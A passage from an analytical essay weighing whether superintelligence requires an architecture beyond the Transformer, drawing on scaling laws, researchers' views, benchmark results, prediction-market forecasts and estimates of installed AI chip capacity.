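When a developer has divided a fixed compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the first term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the second. An infinitely large model would have no first term, so its second term could be larger by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ without raising the loss. It could therefore do with less data by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

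With the published exponents, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, 20 times the roughly 5 trillion parameters Patel estimates for current frontier models. By the same law, making a model 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only 4.5. This is a good argument that scale alone won't close the gap, but the law describes models trained in the usual way, so a different training method might still close it.

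Patel also answers objections to the comparison with humans. One is that evolution did our pre-training. He thinks evolution more probably supplied something like good training settings and goals than the equivalent of trained parameters, because the human genome holds only about 3 GB, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Another objection is that people also see and hear, which would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and reduce the gap to roughly a thousandfold. Patel replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent, so this extra data can't be what makes people clever.

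Still, people start a new task with a lot of knowledge that a new network lacks. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys and enemies, and the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data for a self-driving car therefore exaggerates the difference, since the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how the world works. Patel grants this, but thinks a gap of at least a thousandfold remains. A pretrained model also starts with a lot of knowledge, yet it still needs hundreds of experts to write examples before it becomes good at a new kind of office work.

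The second premise of the necessity argument is weaker here. Superintelligence has to be better than people at intellectual work, but it may not have to learn from as little data as they do. Patel himself says that inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a company trains a model once and can then spread the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficient learning is a problem for work where little data exists, and a system far better than the best scientists would spend much of its time on such work.

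Forethought responds to worries about data by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the same learning algorithm, DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered both games. Similarly, the Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. If AI systems found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, it would probably work for jobs that nobody had in mind when testing it. Collecting the data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

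Forethought lists four ways to reach human data efficiency: better training from scratch, better in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new paradigms. Only the last clearly calls for something beyond today's deep learning. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes changing only the training. It would train a network with far more parameters than the data seems to justify, adjusting them in unusually large steps, in the hope that the network finds general solutions instead of memorising. This is only a proposal, but it suggests that even a very large gain in data efficiency might not need a new architecture.

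### What leading researchers think is missing

Sutskever told Patel that he expects "what people are doing right now will go some distance and then peter out", and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything. His main reason is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Humans are good at mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. He believes this points to some principle of machine learning, and he has ideas about it that he won't discuss publicly. He is often cited in support of the necessity argument, but he didn't say that this principle requires replacing the Transformer. According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling will continue to bring improvements and progress won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing.

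He also said that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which could make human learning harder to match on the installed chips. He heads a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue other ideas, so he has a financial interest in those ideas being necessary, though he may well believe they are regardless.

LeCun comes closest to accepting the whole argument. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, begins by observing that people and animals learn with far less practice than machines. He wants systems that learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. He proposes JEPA as a way to train the part that predicts. This would change the system's overall design, but JEPA can use ordinary Transformers, so much of what he asks for is a new training method.

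Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said publicly in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would also be necessary. He has said that current systems are weak at learning after deployment and at long-term planning, and that their performance is uneven. His remarks were about AGI, not superintelligence, and he did not say that either breakthrough would be a new architecture.

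Two inventors of the Transformer disagree about what comes next. Llion Jones, now at the Japanese company Sakana AI, argued in Munich in January 2026 that even the Transformer was an engineering breakthrough and not an architectural one, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026). He expects the breakthroughs that would close the gap with human intelligence to come from open-ended research, which the industry avoids. He is criticizing how companies choose research projects more than arguing that attention can't work. Łukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI, puts more hope in reasoning models. The shift he describes in a talk summarized in *Learning Powerful Models*, from systems that need large amounts of data to reasoning models that learn from less, is mainly a change in training.

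The two were on opposite sides of a debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced it as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match, with Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI on the post-Transformer side. Applause, measured by a "clapometer", was to decide the winner. Pathway and Liquid AI both develop alternatives to the Transformer, so the event is evidence that companies are working on such alternatives, but weaker evidence that anyone needs them.

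Other industry leaders see no need for a new architecture. Wang, for example, thinks intelligence is no longer the obstacle. Dubach quotes Dario Amodei as saying in March 2026, "We don't see a wall," and takes him to mean progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not from ever larger pre-training runs. If so, Amodei disagrees with Sutskever less than it seems, since Sutskever also expects progress from these methods to continue for some time. They differ over how far it will go, and Amodei's company has raised money on the expectation that it will go far.

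A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on the question in March 2025. The panel asked 475 respondents, most of them academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This shows that many researchers doubted the approach, but the result is often cited as evidence of more than that. The question was about AGI and did not mention Transformers, and someone who expected a Transformer with a new training method to succeed could have answered "very unlikely". Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and they answered before most of the progress in reasoning models.

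### Benchmark results since the survey

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the best tests of the premise about learning. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. This is the score to compare with the March result. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

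The difference between the two September scores is relevant to the third premise, that tools can't make up for what the network lacks, because better handling of the context closed nearly all of the remaining gap. The rise from 0.50% also makes it hard to argue that current systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Progress in mathematics was also fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported a score of 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second for a corrected set of 43, but the corrections could not plausibly account for most of the difference.

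These results count against the prediction that models would stay poor at such tasks without a fundamental change. They count less against Sutskever's position, since he expected improvement to continue. They also can't show that Transformers are enough, because OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. If Astra uses a radically different architecture, its scores would be evidence of that architecture's power. But Astra seems more likely to be a hybrid like Kimi K3, or a Transformer with much more reinforcement learning.

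The scores are also not evidence of superintelligence. A game with a hidden aim and a mathematical problem with a known answer both give a clear result, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Much intellectual work gives no such result. For example, a scientist has to choose which problem deserves three years of effort, and nobody can quickly grade that choice. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games, which would make a high score weaker evidence that a model can learn something new.

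### AI systems as the inventors

Even if superintelligence requires an architecture beyond the Transformer, that may be a poor guide to how long it will take. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes the leading laboratories' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. Under this plan, existing models would only have to become good enough at AI research to find their replacement.

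The history of the Transformer gives this some support. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments that size on chips already installed. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people tested it with more and more compute. If a successor's gain also grows with compute, finding it would require some large experiments too.

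Forethought expects automated researchers eventually to make discoveries as big as the Transformer. Its analysis starts when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects these systems to be numerous and fast but still to need much more data than people to learn something new, which leads to what it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about Transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs written by humans. No such material would exist for an architecture that an AI system had just invented, so the system might be worse at research on the new design than on the old one. It could write its own teaching material, but that would take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if such data problems more than doubled the length of the period of rapid progress.

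This answer assumes that existing methods can automate AI research. Forethought admits that a lack of data might delay that step significantly. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try, and companies may have to record their own staff at work. If models can't acquire this judgement without learning as efficiently as people, human researchers will have to find a way to make models learn that efficiently.

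The fixed number of chips could also slow the search. Forethought uses $r$ for roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Automated research speeds itself up if $r$ is above 1. Forethought suggests that holding training compute constant, which might halve the speed of progress, would also halve $r$. If $r$ were 1.6 with growing compute, for example, it would be 0.8 with constant compute, and each further improvement would take longer than the last. AI researchers confined to today's chips could still find a successor to the Transformer, but it might take them much longer than a forecast based on recent progress suggests.

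## What forecasters say about the Transformer being replaced

People have been betting since at least 2020 on whether a successor to the Transformer will appear soon. Most of them expected the Transformer to stay ahead for the next year or two. Their probabilities varied a lot, and in 2025 ranged from 56% to 98% for nearly the same question.

Most of these forecasts come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site scores them for accuracy. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. A share pays one mana if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.64 means traders collectively put the chance at about 64%.

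### Four forecasts and a wager

In July 2020, Barnett asked Metaculus users whether Transformer-derived architectures would still lead language modelling in December 2025 (*Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*). Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) covered almost the same period, and its rules favoured the Transformer. It would resolve as "no" only if the leading model differed from a Transformer at least as much as a Transformer differs from a recurrent network, and a close call would count as a "yes". Both questions presumably resolved as "yes", since the leading open models at the end of 2025 were Transformers or hybrids that kept some full attention.

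In the best-known bet, Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, wagered that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the top position in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against him. Rush explained in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) that he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new.

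Even so, he expected to lose. He argued that anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead and won't risk a major design change, even to a better one. He also thought chip makers would build their hardware around the Transformer, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He called the wager as much a bet about the sociology of science as about language processing. His reasons for pessimism were mostly about adoption, so a better architecture could exist for years without winning him the bet.

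Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* repeats the wager's proposition for traders. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, which the users will_aldred and elifland wrote in 2024, has the same date and nearly the same wording. The four forecasts moved like this:

| Question | Earlier forecast that the Transformer stays ahead | Later forecast |
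|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2025 | 85% (61 people, October 2024) | 94% (66 people, November 2025) |
| Manifold, "by 2026" | 68% (55 people, December 2024) | 97% (70 people, December 2025) |
| Metaculus, 1 January 2027 | 72% (13 people, October 2024) | 98% (19 people, November 2025) |
| Manifold, 1 January 2027 | 56% (126 people, August 2025) | 64% (129 people, April 2026) |

The figures in the first two rows rose partly because less time was left for anything to happen. The price in the last row also rose, but by much less than one would expect with eight fewer months to go.

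### Why nearly the same question got 98% and 64%

The difference in dates can't explain the gap. In 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the 2027 question was 90%, based on 16 forecasters, while the probability on Manifold that August was 56%.

Uncertainty about how to count hybrids is a better explanation. One Manifold trader complained that the wager's website gave no details, and another asked how hybrids such as Jamba would count. A third had asked Rush and reported that a mixture of experts counts as a Transformer if the experts are Transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush wasn't sure how to count a diffusion model made mostly of Transformer blocks and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

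This uncertainty alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that an ordinary Transformer leads on 1 January 2027, a 68% chance that a hybrid does, and a 2% chance that something else does. If $q$ is the chance that the judges accept a hybrid as Transformer-like, the chance of a "yes" is

$$0.30+0.68\,q$$

Three people can agree completely about what researchers will build and still get different probabilities. Someone sure that hybrids count gets 98%, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance they count gets 64%, and someone sure they don't count gets 30%.

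Play money probably matters too. In April 2026, a trader who was certain of a "yes" could buy shares at 0.64 and make a 56% profit in about eight months. With real money and clear rules, traders would probably have pushed the price much higher. Manifold traders were also less confident than Metaculus forecasters about the end of 2025 (68% in December 2024, against 85% in October 2024), even though Manifold's rules for that question were fairly clear and favoured the Transformer. So vague criteria are unlikely to be the only reason.

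The 98% isn't very solid either, since it comes from about twenty people. One of the "key factors" listed beside the forecast is that Google's PaLM and Nvidia's Megatron lead the benchmarks, a claim that was years out of date by late 2025. Another is the quadratic cost of attention, which the page marks as a reason to expect Transformers to stay ahead, though that looks backwards.

With so few forecasters, newcomers can also move the figure a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an aggregate forecast can change just because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind. The Metaculus figure rose from 72% to 98% as the number of forecasters grew from 13 to 19, so part of the rise may have come from the six new forecasters.

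### Which designs count as Transformers

Some questions do define "Transformer", but in different ways. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has one of the more careful definitions. Under it, a model is a Transformer if attention layers hold more than half of the parameters in the layers that move information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space operations such as Mamba don't. If nobody outside the company can tell whether a model qualifies, the question resolves according to the developer's own description of the model.

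Under this rule, Kimi K3 is a Transformer because its 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention are a form of linear attention. A hybrid with mostly Mamba-2 layers is not a Transformer, even though Mamba-2 is also a form of linear attention.

Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is much more generous to the Transformer. It allows recurrent layers alongside attention, and methods that produce many tokens in parallel. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* goes the other way and counts a "significant fusion" of a Transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided the model is also clearly better in some important respect and about as good at most tasks. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* says outright that hybrids don't count as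 a loss for the Transformer. Applying these rules to three designs gives:

| Manifold question | Kimi K3 | Hybrid with mostly Mamba-2 layers | Text diffusion with a Transformer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of dominance before 2028 | Transformer | Transformer | Unclear |
| First AGI | Transformer | New architecture | Transformer |
| Best multimodal model, end of 2027 | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
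| Significant advance by end of 2026 | Unclear | New architecture, if good enough | New architecture, if good enough |

The prices don't follow the definitions closely. The question about multimodal models has the broadest definition of a Transformer, yet ten traders gave it only 63% in October 2025. On the question about the first AGI, Manifold showed a price of 51% on 1 February 2026, which had fallen to 44% three weeks later. In a small market, a single trader can cause a change of that size.

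The forecast for a significant advance depends heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2025 the question required a design "meaningfully different from a transformer", and Manifold showed 46% from three traders. By September its author had changed "transformer" to "auto-regressive transformer", meaning one that writes one token after another, and Manifold showed 39% from six traders. In May 2026 the probability was 28%, with 22 traders. One automated account put the chance at 75%, on the grounds that a new model called Mamba-3 already met every condition. Another trader disputed this and told the account to reread the criteria.

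A related Polymarket betting market, *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*, stood at 9% in May 2026. It resolves as "yes" if a diffusion language model (dLLM) reaches first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a ranking of language models. Total trading came to only about $3,000, according to an Accrue page of the same title that copies the market's rules. A "yes" wouldn't mean that the top model had stopped using attention, since most text diffusion models use a Transformer inside.

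### Two estimates of the yearly chance

On 19 April 2026, six traders put the chance that Transformers would lose their dominant position before 2028 at 15%. That left about 20 months. If the chance is the same in every year and $p$ is the chance over $T$ years, the yearly chance is

$$h=1-(1-p)^{1/T}=1-0.85^{12/20}\approx 0.09$$

or 9% a year.

Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same answer without using market forecasts. It treats every yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, then adjusts for the record so far. If something has happened in $s$ of the past $n$ years, the chance that it happens next year is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and nothing has replaced it in the nine years since, so the rule gives 1/11, or about 9%.

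The two methods give different answers over longer periods. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a replacement within the next $m$ years is

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

which is 50% for ten years. A constant 9% a year gives 61%. Laplace's figure is lower because each further year without a replacement is evidence that replacements are rare.

The agreement at 9% is weak evidence, because traders had staked only 155 mana on the question about dominance and the same calculation gives very different rates for other questions. Metaculus's 98% in November 2025 works out at less than 2% a year. Manifold's price for the wager works out at about 34% a year in August 2025 and 47% a year in April 2026, when the price was 64%. By this measure, traders had become more doubtful about the Transformer even though the price had risen. The two Metaculus forecasts of October 2024 do agree closely, at 13% and 14% a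 year.

Laplace's rule has a different weakness in that it leaves out nearly everything known about the subject. It would give the same 1 in 11 whether ten people or ten thousand were looking for a successor. It also leaves out the hybrids that have already replaced most of the attention layers in some leading models, and the cost of moving an industry to a new design.

Even a reliable estimate of the chance that the Transformer will be replaced would not tell us how likely a new architecture is to bring superintelligence. A new architecture could take over because it processes long texts at half the price, even if it learns no more from its training compute than a Transformer does. Rush would then win the wager, but superintelligence would be about as far away as before. Transformers would also take longer to lose their dominance than to be overtaken. The question about 2028 requires them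 to lose most of four fields, including computer vision and time-series forecasting, so a much better language architecture found in 2027 would almost certainly come too late to count.

### Forecasts of AGI and what follows it

The claim also requires the successor to arrive before existing methods reach superintelligence, so it matters how long those methods are likely to take. Few forecasters give a date for superintelligence. Most give one for AGI or an earlier milestone, and these dates differ by decades.

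The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel whether and when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

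These dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and the experts see a 20% chance that it doesn't. The year by which they think AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than 2050. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the date would be in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

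The panel's forecast may prove too cautious on one short-term measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80% success took experts 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to that forecast.

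*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, said that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert then gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the claimed proof, produced with Claude's help, holds up, that milestone came about fourteen years before 2040.

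The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

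In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and added a simple way to check them. Let $U$ be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time until $U$ reaches a target is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{target}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses are that $U$ is now 2 and has to reach 20, and that $d$ is five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. This date depends on quantities that are hard to measure. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks that figure is biased downward. Staff at Anthropic estimated 4 in an internal survey.

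A third member of the project is less confident, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All three forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so any pause or regulation would delay the real dates. An automated coder is also far from a superintelligence. The project places another milestone between the two, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

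### The chance that a successor comes first

If existing methods reached superintelligence after exactly $T$ years, the chance that something had replaced the Transformer by then would be $1-(1-h)^T$. For three assumed values of $h$ this gives:

| Years until existing methods reach superintelligence | 3% a year | 9% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 61% | 89% |
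| 24 | 52% | 90% | over 99% |

Someone who expects existing methods to produce superintelligence in three years should therefore think it unlikely that a successor to the Transformer will arrive first, unless they expect one very soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI in about 24 years, and a successor is likely to arrive before then even if the chance in any given year is quite low.

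The table treats the two dates as independent, which is probably wrong. Forecasts of AGI include every route to it. Some experts may say 2050 because they think researchers have to find a new architecture first, in which case 2050 isn't a date for existing methods.

Short timelines, by contrast, depend on automated AI research, which would also speed up the search for a successor. If automated researchers made five years' progress at today's pace in one year, a 9% yearly chance of a successor would rise to about 38%. A short timeline still lowers the chance that a successor comes first, but by less than the table suggests.

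The market on the first AGI avoids some of this, because its traders have to consider both dates together. In February 2026 they gave a Transformer a 44% chance, which leaves 56% for something else. At 9% a year, a replacement would take almost nine years to become that likely, so these traders either expected AGI well after 2030 or thought it would need a new architecture. In the same month, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* stood at only 31%, with eight traders.

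Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether a new architecture will make superintelligence possible on the chips already installed. The Manifold question *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* probably comes closest. In May 2026 its nine traders gave 7% to Transformers being enough for AGI, 50% to breakthroughs that build on them, 5% to a different kind of large model, such as Mamba, and 38% to a complete change of paradigm.

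These figures imply a 43% chance that AGI needs something other than the Transformer. But the example given for a change of paradigm is JEPA, which can run on ordinary Transformers, so the 43% includes some outcomes in which no new architecture appears. The question is also about AGI rather than superintelligence, and traders didn't have to consider how many chips it would need.

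## Whether the chips already installed would be enough

By the middle of 2026, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 30 million Nvidia H100s. In a year at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could do about 760 times as much computation as the largest known training run. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so we can't tell whether the chips are enough. But we can work out how much a gain as big as the Transformer's would add, and how soon today's chips will be a small part of the world's total.

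### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang occurs when the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that if the owners of that hardware switch it to AI, many more powerful systems will probably soon follow the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still very expensive, powerful systems will stay rare for a while.

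Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument, then popular among AI researchers, that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060 because cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and the software would follow within about two decades after that. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), identifies the step from hardware to software as the weak one. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically.

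Shulman and Sandberg then compared what would happen if hardware was the bottleneck with what would happen if software was. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can barely afford to run it, probably on one of the world's largest computers. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and progress will have to wait for new machines. If it is software, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck. Suppose a computer able to run one human-level AI becomes affordable in 2030, the price of computation halves every two years, and the software arrives in 2050. The same money then buys enough computing power to run 2^10, or about 1,000, copies on the first day. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and then advance very suddenly.

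Salamon (2011) added that spare hardware could run an AI at far more than human speed. Muehlhauser (2012) was more careful and would not assume that faster computers necessarily mean faster "thought".

Today's chips would be enough only if the bottleneck were software. Those chips are already in use, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. An overhang in 2026 would therefore consist of busy chips that their owners could switch to more valuable work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few companies could make that decision. A laboratory that found a successor architecture would still have to rent chips from them or, if it belonged to one of them, compete with other departments for chips.

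### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most recent total, about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six.

That second figure is also the total sold by mid-2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That implies about 31 million by mid-2026, and growth at the same rate would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of the year. The calculations below use 30 million.

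Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can do by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most of Epoch's estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little while most chips are so new.

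Growth in sales of AI computing power has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 130 million by then.

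Peak speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents the chips can run. The 4.6 in the title of Li's article is the growth in capacity for agentic inference, in which a model takes many steps on a long task. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch models a workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the connections between chips matter as well as arithmetic. By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has the capacity of eight of its older H200s. In a test with Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of what Epoch's model predicted.

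### The human brain as a yardstick

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

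Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second, so the mid-2026 stock compares with human brains like this:

| FLOP per second for one brain | Brains' worth of peak speed in 30 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 billion |
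| 10^15 | 30 million |
| 10^17 | 300,000 |
| 10^21 | 30 |

If the middle figure is right, a single H100 is about as fast as a brain. But the Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP per second in 2008, and nobody could make it think like a person. Speed matters less than Carlsmith's condition about having the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, storing a brain would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. Thirty million H100s could then hold only 24,000 separate brains. Copies of one brain could share a single set of parameters, as copies of a language model do, unless each copy had to learn from its own work.

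The number of brains is also the wrong measure of superintelligence, because the world already has eight billion human brains and a superintelligence has to be far better than the best of them. Nobody has a method for calculating how many FLOP that would take.

### Byrnes's case for very little compute

In the most extreme version of the overhang argument, superintelligence would need only a tiny part of the chips already installed. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario, common in discussions of AI risk ten or twenty years ago, in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. The system needs so little computation that it is a "brain in a box in a basement". Many people abandoned this scenario when language models turned out to need enormous data centres. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning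 algorithms, still thinks something close to it is likely.

He starts from the human brain, which shows that a very powerful way of learning exists. He believes it has a fairly simple core, partly because the cortex has a similar structure throughout yet learns vision, language and mathematics. He doesn't think language models have this core or will reach superintelligence without it. He expects that once researchers find this core, they will need little further work to get from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence. He also expects the superintelligence to need few chips, because the brain needs little energy and little data.

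A rough calculation supports the last part. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years (6.3 × 10^8 seconds). A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak could do as much in 18 days. A first version that was 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. So if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the installed chips are almost certainly enough to train it, even if he is badly wrong about how efficient it will be at first.

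The other premises are much easier to doubt. The fact that nobody has found such a method yet is fairly weak evidence against it, since neural networks were out of fashion for decades before they worked well. A stronger objection is that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain's starting conditions, and a simple learning rule may be useless without them. As Patel points out, the genome is small, which limits how much evolution can have stored there. But a good set of drives and learning settings could fit in very little space and still take researchers a long time to find.

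Critics also doubt that so little work would turn an irrelevant system into a superintelligence. New methods in machine learning have usually started out mediocre and improved through years of testing at increasing scale. If the successor followed this pattern, large companies would notice it while it was merely promising and spend heavily on it, and it would reach superintelligence in a data centre. Byrnes can reply that those earlier methods were all far less capable than the brain, but they are the only track record there is. The installed chips could be enough whether superintelligence is first reached in a basement or a data centre.

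Language models might also find the new method themselves. The discovery would then require the data centres that ran them, even if the finished system needed little hardware.

### Training, copies and experiments

To be enough, the installed chips would have to train the system, run enough copies of it to be useful, and carry out the experiments that lead to it. The table shows how much training compute three sets of chips could supply at 40% of peak speed. The last two columns show what that compute would be worth if a successor to the Transformer brought as large a gain as the Transformer did, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated at 77-fold for 2017 budgets and 352-fold for 2023 budgets.

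| Chips | Time | Multiple of Grok 4 | With a gain of 77 | With a gain of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known data centre (700,000 H100-equivalents) | 100 days | 5 | 370 | 1,700 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 (1.7 million) | 100 days | 12 | 900 | 4,100 |
| The world's chips in mid-2026 (30 million) | 1 year | 760 | 58,000 | 270,000 |

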